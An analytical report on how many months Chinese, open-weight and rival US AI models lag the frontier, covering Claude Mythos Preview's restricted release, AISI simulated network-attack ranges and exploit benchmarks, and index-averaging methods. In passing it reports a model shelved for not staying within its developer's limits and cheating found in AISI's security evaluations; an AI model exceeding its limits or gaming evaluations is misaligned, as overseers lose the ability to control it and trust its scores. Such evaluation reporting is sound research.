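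Converting the 18-point gap into months requires the date an American model first reached 47 under the new method, which Tom's Hardware does not give. Its own figure of nine months is a projection of what might happen if tighter controls on chips and distillation hold Chinese developers back. It also cites Epoch for a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5, but this looks like Epoch's October figure for cyber capabilities.

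Raschka's estimate from 3 December, the most recent in units of time, is that K3.1 Pro lags by about three months. In July, scaling01 measured a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for K3. The two used different methods, so these figures suggest but do not establish that the lag has grown.

The lag in coding and agent work has probably widened since July, when K3 came unusually close to the public frontier. There is no good evidence yet that it is longer than it was in the spring, when K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5. The next Chinese releases may be slow to narrow it. Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had postponed its next models because it lacked advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware reported that users were less impressed by Alibaba's new Qwen 4 than by the company's earlier models.

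## Claude Mythos Preview and other models withheld from the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model to date and reports large gains on many benchmarks. According to Willison (2026), writing on the day of the announcement, Anthropic claimed that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare.

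Claude Mythos Preview has come closer to being secret than any other landmark result since GPT-3. Rivals knew the model existed and how well it scored, but most could not use it, study its answers or train on them.

### From internal use to a public version

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts using an early version internally | 24 February | −42 |
| Anthropic announces the model and gives about 50 partners access | 7 April | 0 |
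| Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 2 June | 56 |
| Anthropic releases a public successor, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 |

The first date comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card. Going by that date, Anthropic held the early version for at least six weeks. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, and the company may have finished it only shortly before the announcement.

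The partners received the model through a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, but not OpenAI. As a partner, Google, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, could use the model, at least for defensive work. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

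Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview but described its training only in general terms. It said it trained the model on public web data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data, then did substantial further training. As with GPT-4, rivals learned how capable a model could be but very little about how to build one.

The public successor came nine weeks after the announcement in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they are the same model, except that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation. The public therefore got most of the model's general ability in June, while only vetted partners had access to its security skills.

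Even partners lost access to Mythos 5 for a time, according to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the US government gave its approval and lifted export controls on the model. The next version, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small group.

### OpenAI's match in the same month

The clearest comparison with rivals comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", on which an AI agent must carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

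In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared later that month, also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The replication lag on this test was at most 23 days, by far the shortest for any landmark result described so far.

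Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real ones, because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

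GPT-5.5 had also matched an outdated version of Mythos Preview. AISI later received a newer version, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No other model, including GPT-5.5, had completed Cooling Tower.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a similar difference after combining about fifteen security benchmarks into a version of its index called the Cyber-ECI. The early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

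At the trend's pace, OpenAI would have needed roughly another four months to reach the April version, though the two intervals overlap. By late July, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed models finish "The Last Ones", the best in 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI do not say which developer made that model, so the result does not show when a rival caught up with the April version.

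The size of Anthropic's lead also depends on the skill. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which means working out how to take advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview was far ahead at exploit development, but the evidence on finding flaws is much weaker.

Project Glasswing's partners found more flaws than before. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased.

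The free program curl offers a better test, because its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools, so rivals may not have been far behind at finding flaws.

### Why a rival got there within weeks

OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, because a new frontier model needs a base model, experiments and safety tests, which take months. OpenAI could have made late adjustments after 7 April, since the last stages of training can be quick. DeepSeek did all of the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 in about 12 days.

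More likely, both companies had been improving the same general skills for some time. AISI tracks the length of security task that the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, before either model came out, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Data on ordinary software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's trend by a wide margin in the same month.

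The similar pace in the two fields suggests that skill at hacking comes largely from skill at programming and at long tasks in general. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 supports this. The company built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. Z.ai reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up that training.

If that is how the skill arises, Anthropic may have had no special hacking technique for OpenAI to discover. Any lab that trained a large model hard enough on programming would get a similar result at about the same time. Withholding the model could not slow a rival already training one that way. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it would not be long before such capabilities spread.

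The range results cannot show whether the two companies used the same methods or which one reached this level of capability first. OpenAI may have had GPT-5.5 working internally before Anthropic announced its own model, much as DeepMind had Gopher while GPT-3 still seemed unrivalled. The 23-day gap is between two public dates, so it does not measure how long Anthropic's methods stayed useful.

### Open-weight models on security tasks

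Open-weight developers took longer. Their lag matters more in security than in most fields, because developers cannot monitor or ban a model's users, or withdraw the model, once they have published its weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short security tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then looked for the closed models with the most similar success rates. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight models from January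 to September 2025.

On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. The upper end of AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from this result. V4 Pro did worse, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 had not been at the frontier in security even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was longer than seven months.

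AISI has only a few ranges, so it gives them less weight than the short tasks. A model that stalls halfway through a range may lack the security skill for the next step, or it may be bad at carrying out a long plan.

The token limit may weaken the short-task results, because newer models gain the most from a higher limit. To check, AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. The same month, AISI reported on its *Blog* that it had found cheating in all of its security evaluations, which adds some doubt to every score here.

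The models also differ greatly in price at the same token limit. At the developers' advertised rates, one full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs make up for some unreliability, but they don't help with a step that the model can never complete.

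The four-to-seven-month gap is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because the two open models matched only closed models released before it. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon an open-weight model will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Epoch's longer estimate

The lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI reported on 16 October 2026 is for GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI. GLM-5.3 was announced on 14 August, so it had matched the closed frontier of January or February, again before Mythos Preview.

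Most of the benchmarks in the June edition of the index test exploit development, and only one is explicitly about defence. Epoch AI collected the scores from several sources, including the developers' own reports, and read some off published graphs. It also had to estimate the highest achievable score on benchmarks that contain faulty or impossible tasks, which it put at 95 per cent for CyberGym and 65 per cent for another benchmark.

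The two studies seem to conflict. AISI found that GLM-5.2 had reached the level of the February models by June, but on Epoch's index even the stronger GLM-5.3 had not passed that level by August. The difference in tests probably explains most of the conflict. AISI's short tasks cover a range of security skills, while the index focuses more on exploit development, where open-weight models are weakest. On ExploitBench, which tests that skill on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

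Z.ai's own results are similarly uneven. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. The CyberGym lead means little because Epoch AI had judged the test essentially saturated in June.

Later in October, in a more realistic test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an open-weight model can now do serious exploit development. We can't calculate a lag from this result, because Epoch's summary does not include the date when a closed model could first do the same.

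Z.ai, too, briefly withheld GLM-5.3 from the public. In August it gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, before releasing the weights.

### The first Chinese model to finish the range

Kimi K3 is the first Chinese model known to have finished the range "The Last Ones", with UK AISI and CAISI reporting one success in ten attempts. Moonshot announced the model 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI had listed no further range tests of open-weight models by 26 October, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro can also finish it.

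K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence that it matched even the first version of Mythos Preview, which finished three times. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Attempts finished | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
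| GLM-5.2 | June | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

K3 got slightly further than Opus 4.6 but clearly not as far as Mythos Preview. By this measure it was three to five months behind. The leading American models by then averaged 28.5 steps.

K3 was further behind at exploit development. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and never managed to run any code the attacker chooses on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary users of the public versions would get less help than the testers did. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

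The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in security. This is plausible because Fable 5 does not answer security questions, so a rival that trained on its outputs would learn little about hacking from them. If so, Anthropic's restrictions kept rivals from copying the skill for a while. But K3 was also well behind in mathematics, where Fable 5 does answer questions, so it may just have been weaker outside everyday coding and office work.

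### Better models inside the laboratories

For the 15 weeks between 24 February and 9 June, Anthropic used a stronger model than any it sold to the public. In a risk report, Anthropic says its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for programming and generating data. A company can therefore use a withheld model to help build its next one, while its rivals cannot.

Kimi K3 came 142 days after Anthropic began using the early version and 100 days after the announcement. Outsiders can calculate the longer gap only because Anthropic chose to publish the February date.

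OpenAI also had stronger unreleased models by the autumn. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had begun to reach customers only that month. The report shows that OpenAI had a newer model close to release, but not how much better it was or when its training ended.

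OpenAI has published more evidence about a second unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians can confirm the results with Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI or having access to the model. The other results are less certain, and OpenAI says they could contain errors.

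The manuscripts are a selection of the model's successes, so they do not show how often it failed, how much computing each result took or whether it was equally strong in other fields. They also make it harder to tell whether a rival has later matched the model's ability, because the rival's model may have been trained on the published proofs.

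## Average lags since 2023 and how far to trust them

The cases so far support a lag of 23 days to 23 months, depending on the landmark used. An average over many models depends less on any one landmark, but published averages for Chinese and open-weight developers still range from about three to ten months, mostly because analysts measure the lag differently.

### Epoch AI's average for Chinese models

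Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025, using the ECI.

1. For each country, list every model that had the country's highest score when it came out. Drop the first on each list, because the index's data start in January 2023 and those two models were probably not at the true frontier.
2. Pick a day and take the score of the best Chinese model available.
3. Find the last date on which the leading American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal.
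4. Count the time between the two dates, repeat for every other day, and average the results.

On 31 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. Every leading American model had scored less than that until OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8, on 16 April. Counted from 15 April, the day before that release, the lag was 260 days, or 8.5 months.

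A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops. The average therefore includes the waiting time between releases. A replication lag covers a single pair of models and stops growing once the rival has caught up.

The average lag was seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The 14-month lag ended in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4.

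Epoch's four-month minimum does not fit its stated rule. When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the only American model more than a point better was the full o1, which was 34 days old, so the literal rule gives a lag of about one month on that day. Epoch may have counted from the release of the American model that the Chinese one matched, since four months is close to the time between o1-preview and R1. This method adds the time the matched model spent in the lead. Seven months is still a fair summary of how old the matched American models were, but the literal rule would probably give a shorter average.

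### Three, four or six months for open-weight models

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which it reported as three months. For each score that both kinds of model had reached, it measured the time between a closed model reaching it and an open-weight model doing so, then averaged these gaps over scores instead of days. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

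The lag varied a lot over that period. It disappeared for a while in the summer of 2024 because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI went back to averaging over days and found a lag of four months. It also used a new test for whether an open-weight model had caught up, based on a method called bootstrapping. Epoch repeatedly drew a random sample of its benchmark scores, with some scores repeated and others left out, and refitted the whole index each time. If the open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these refits, Epoch counted the two as level.

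That test is lenient because an open-weight model can lose the comparison in 94 of 100 refits and still count as having caught up. If the open-weight model's main estimate has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

The two rules can give different lags for the same model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On 1 May 2026 it was the best open-weight model, with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so the lag under the strict rule was 165 days, or 5.4 months. If K2.6 also beat December's GPT-5.2 Pro in 5 per cent of refits, but fell short of that share against the leading models of 5 February, the lag under the other rule would run only from 4 February, which is 86 days, or 2.8 months.

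Six months is the better central estimate, because the 5 per cent rule resolves every doubt in the open-weight model's favour and so produces close to the shortest lag that the data allow. The difference in scores also supports this estimate. The best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the frontier (90 per cent interval 7 to 11), which is equivalent to 6.4 months at the recent pace of about 15 points a year.

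Epoch described the 2026 lag of four months as slightly larger than the three-month lag from October 2025. The increase is weak evidence of a real change, because the method had changed and four months was well inside the earlier interval.

The average lag was 3.5 months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese ones, even though the two groups overlap heavily. Part of the gap comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which shortened the open-weight lag but was not Chinese. The two calculations also used different rules for deciding when a model had caught up, and different kinds of average. The published results do not show how much each difference contributed.

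Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its 2026 figure may be too low. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers put more effort into raising scores on the public ones.

### Public and private benchmarks

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks estimated the effect of private questions directly. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the closed frontier on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, which included FrontierMath, WeirdML and METR's tests of long software tasks.

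The analysts measured lags on each benchmark separately, so they did not need a combined index. They divided each benchmark into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For instance, where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and R1 the first open-weight one, the lag was 4.3 months. If the same two models set the lag for several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted it only once, which left about 110 data points.

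The main weakness is that the data may omit models. If nobody tested the open-weight model that first crossed a threshold, the measured lag is too long. A missing closed model makes it too short. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each crossing was plausibly the first, and excluded those that failed. They checked some of its judgements by hand and overruled several, always to include a data point they thought Claude had been too cautious about. They published the reasons for each decision so others can check them, but another judge could have chosen a somewhat different set.

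Several other problems could make the measured lag too long:

- To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores.
- The first model across a threshold has often had a lucky run. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.
- OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, and the testers of the ARC-AGI puzzles sent questions through closed developers' own services. Either could have raised closed models' scores.

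Other problems could make the estimated lag too short. Developers may train on the kinds of task that benchmarks use, even if they have never seen the questions. The largest closed developers also have more business customers, and so get more feedback from real work. The analysts therefore suspected that the lag is longer on real work than even on the private benchmarks, but called this speculation.

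Data quality was also uneven. Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, had a single independent tester run every model under comparable conditions. Many older scores, including most MMLU scores, came from the developers.

Training on public tests may not explain all of the roughly four-month difference between public and private benchmarks, because the private ones also cover different skills. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests were private, so open-weight models may be further behind on the private benchmarks because they reason less well.

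Annual exams can help separate the two explanations, because each new exam has the same format but fresh questions. In a late 2025 comparison of results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics exams, Chinese models scored an average of 21 per cent lower on the newer exam, while Western models scored 10 per cent lower. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Scores from two other testers showed much smaller differences. In one set, Chinese models dropped 19 per cent and Western models 16 per cent, and in the other the drops were 11.2 and 10.8 per cent. Chinese developers may fit their models more closely to known questions, but these results are too mixed to establish that.

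Private tests are still the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar problems. CAISI measured a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on private tests. That is at the lower end of the 17-benchmark analysis's range for private tests.

Indices made up mainly of public tests can give far shorter lags for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to measure the lag of every open-weight model that set a new open-weight record. V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag of the 23 record-setters. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind.

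Part of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. yaroslavvb measured each lag on the day the open-weight model came out, when the lag is shortest. Epoch's daily average also includes the weeks or months before the next release.

It is unclear whether the lag has grown since early 2025. In the 17-benchmark analysis, it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private tests. Because these are separate sets of tests, their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real. But yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months.

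The 9.8-month peak is doubtful because it depends on matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. In Epoch AI's data from October 2025, V3 scored 132.3, above the 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only six months old when V3 came out. Artificial Analysis scores every older model on a 2026 set of hard tests, so yaroslavvb warns that the order of the weakest models is unreliable. Without that peak, there is much less reason to think the lag has shrunk.

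Cloutier and colleagues object to using any single set of benchmarks over several years, because each benchmark reflects what its makers cared about at the time. A test from 2023 is of little use for measuring agents, and most models from 2023 completely fail agent tests. The ECI reduces this problem by linking old and new tests but can't remove it. An average lag since 2023 therefore combines, for example, the time rivals took to match GPT-4 at answering questions with the time they took to match later models at writing software.

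### Landmarks that nobody has matched yet

All of these averages are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader reached the level of today's best rival model. A government estimating how long its lead will last needs the forward-looking lag, which is the time rivals will take to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can measure that until the rivals get there.

When a rival has already matched a landmark, the two approaches give the same number but date it differently. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 is both how long OpenAI's lead of September 2024 lasted and how far behind DeepSeek was in January 2025.

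Landmark models that no rival has matched cause the problem. Suppose it is May of year 3 and a leader has released five landmark models.

| Landmark | Released | Matched after | Age in May, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | 4 months | – |
| B | July, year 1 | 6 months | – |
| C | January, year 2 | 8 months | – |
| D | July, year 2 | Not yet matched | 10 months |
| E | January, year 3 | Not yet matched | 4 months |

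The average for the three matched landmarks is 6 months. This leaves out D, which has gone unmatched for 10 months, and E, because their final lags aren't yet known. Even if rivals matched both tomorrow, the average would rise to 6.4 months. If D takes 12 months and E takes 14, it will be 8.8 months.

Dropping the unmatched landmarks can also create a false trend. If an analyst plots each lag at the date of the landmark, a landmark from January can appear on a chart made in May only if a rival matched it within four months. The most recent lags will therefore look short, so rivals will seem to be speeding up. The 17-benchmark analysis avoids this by plotting each lag at the date when the open-weight model caught up.

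Epoch AI's October 2025 average lag of 3.5 months covers only scores that both open-weight and closed models had reached. The highest-scoring open-weight model was the May 2025 version of R1, at 139.6, while GPT-5 scored 150. The average leaves out the roughly ten points between them, which make up most of the progress closed developers had made since the full o1. Epoch had too few results to score some newer open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the true gap was probably smaller.

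Averaging over days is better in this respect, because the measured lag grows each day a landmark goes unmatched. But the average still measures how far behind the rival is today, not how long the newest landmark will stay unmatched.

80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, China's best models now score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. It advises readers to expect Chinese models to pose the dangers of today's best American models in about six months. That forecast assumes a steady lag. If the lag is growing, as the 17-benchmark analysis found, the wait will be longer than six and a half months. A change in the supply of chips or in access to American models' outputs could also lengthen it.

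### A gap in points is not a lag in months

News reports often give the gap between two models as a difference in score. For example, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence had found a 3 per cent gap on LiveBench, and called it a record low.

To convert that gap into a lag in months, we also need the date when an American model first reached 81.1 points, the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek released its model in September, so it was one month behind if an American model first reached that score in August, but eight months behind if one did so in January. The gap would be 3 per cent in either case.

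The gap in benchmark scores can shrink even when the rival is just as many months behind. Suppose the leading model scores 60 in January, 75 in April, 82 in July and 83 in October. A rival that scores 60 in April is 20 per cent behind, and if it scores 82 in October, it is only 1 per cent behind. Both times it matches the leader's score from three months earlier, and the gap has narrowed only because the benchmark is saturating.

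Near the top of a benchmark, a small difference in score can also reflect a large difference in ability. Under the ECI's formula, raising a test score from 96 to 99 per cent takes about 12 times the capability gain needed to raise it from 50 to 53 per cent.

Lea read the 3 per cent as "comparable performance", which is reasonable for the tasks LiveBench covers. He cautioned that such rankings shift. The Business Times reported that V4.1 Flash ranked sixth overall and that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

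The ECI has no upper limit, which makes gaps from different years easier to compare, but the same gap in points can represent different lags in time. Epoch AI found that the frontier began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. It now rises by about 15 points a year. A rival that stayed 7 points behind throughout would therefore have seen its lag fall from 10.6 months to 5.6 months.

### The lag among American laboratories

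American developers are much closer to one another. According to Epoch AI, 17 models held first place on the ECI between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. Any higher score counts as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so some of these short leads were really ties.

The Decoder described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but many of the changes were between two models from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o1 took first place from its own o1-mini, as did its GPT-5 from o3-pro and its GPT-5 Pro from GPT-5. On the scores in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, first place passed from one company to another only about five times between June 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI held it for 194 days from September 2024 and for 216 days from April 2025.

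A company can keep first place that long with rivals close behind if it keeps releasing slightly better models. A better measure of the lag is how long another company took to come within a point of each new leading model. The table shows this for the leading models since November 2025.

| Leading model | Released | ECI | First model from another company within one point | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
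| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 153.8 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 155.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 155.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic), 158.3 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 161.0 | 47 |

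The median is 47 days, also about seven weeks. Five cases is a small sample, and the data contain no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic may therefore have already been level with GPT-5.5 Pro, or ahead of it, when OpenAI released it.

Lags this short mean that each company was already training its next model when the other released its own, as when OpenAI quickly matched Mythos Preview on a security test.

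Seven weeks is also how long the fastest rival took to catch up. Other American companies have been much further behind. Meta was 19.5 months behind in February 2026, measured against a straight line through the frontier's ECI scores. Two months later it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6, almost the same as the four-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Meta therefore made up more than a year with a single release.

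### The estimates side by side

Tom's Hardware reports that the software organisation Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. NDTV presented AISI's estimate of four to seven months as a sign that Chinese models were catching up with America's frontier systems faster than before, but the table omits this estimate because AISI tested only security tasks.

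| Rival | Measure | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest other US company | Within one ECI point, median of five cases | November 2025 to June 2026 | 1.5 | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| Chinese | ECI, within one point | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese | Dozens of tests | Late 2026 | 6.5 | 80,000 Hours |
| Open-weight | ECI, not significantly worse, average over scores | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
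| Open-weight | ECI, not significantly worse, average over days | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | ECI, strictly higher, average over days | January to May 2026 | 6 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 | 17-benchmark analysis |
| Open-weight | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 | 17-benchmark analysis |
| Open-weight (GLM-5.2) | Artificial Analysis index, on release | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
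| Open-weight | Mozilla's estimate | September 2026 | 3 to 6 | Tom's Hardware |
| Open-weight (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Earlier frontier scores | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |

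## How rivals close the gap

Rivals have matched some landmark results within weeks and others only after more than a year and a half, with very different amounts of help from the original developers. The table compares the main cases so far and adds two from biology, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, which predict the shapes of molecules.

| Landmark | What the developer disclosed | Could rivals use it? | Matching model | Match's training compute | Lag (months) |
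|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Design and settings, but no weights or code | Yes | Gopher | Probably more than GPT-3's | 19 |
| AlphaFold 2 | An outline of the design | No | RoseTTAFold (near match) | Perhaps half | 7 |
| GPT-4 | Scores, but no method | Yes | Claude 3 Opus | About 0.8 times | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | A detailed description, but no code | Only on a restricted website | Chai-1 | Unknown | 4 |
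| o1 | Scores and the general idea | Yes, without its raw reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Perhaps a tenth | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Scores, but no method | Yes, but not officially in China | Kimi K2.6 | Unknown | 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Scores and a general account of training | Selected partners only | GPT-5.5 (one security test) | Unknown | Under 1 |

Seven cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Disclosure, access and rivals' resources all changed over the same years, so the details of each case are more informative than the lags alone, which can't separate these effects. OpenAI explained far more about GPT-3 than about GPT-4 or o1, yet GPT-3 has the longest lag. Mythos Preview was the hardest of the language models to use and has the shortest lag. The large increase in money, chips and skilled people going into AI between 2020 and 2026 is a likelier explanation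 for this pattern than any advantage to rivals from getting less help.

### Published methods

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind announced its results in November 2020, after winning the CASP14 competition, but gave only an outline of the design. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew the main components and knew that a single network produced the finished structure from sets of related protein sequences. They did not know the exact architecture, the training techniques or the loss functions, which are the formulas minimised during training.

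A small team of academics built RoseTTAFold from that outline and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full paper. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold's predictions scored 80.3 per cent for similarity to the true shapes and AlphaFold 2's scored 90.2, according to Epoch AI's reading of a graph. An outline was therefore enough for a capable team to come within about ten points of AlphaFold 2 in about seven months. The missing details may explain the gap, but the academics also seem to have used less compute.

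AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in May 2024 with a detailed description of the method but no code. Baidu released a rival, HelixFold3, at the end of August and said its accuracy was comparable. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 got 77 per cent of structures right on a standard test of how small molecules bind to proteins, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT released another equivalent model, Boltz-1, in November, the same month that Google DeepMind gave academics the AlphaFold 3 code.

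Withholding AlphaFold 3's code therefore delayed rivals by four months at most. They caught up faster and more completely than the RoseTTAFold team had, probably in part because they had a full description. But they could also build on AlphaFold 2's code, which DeepMind released in 2021, and some were well-funded companies.

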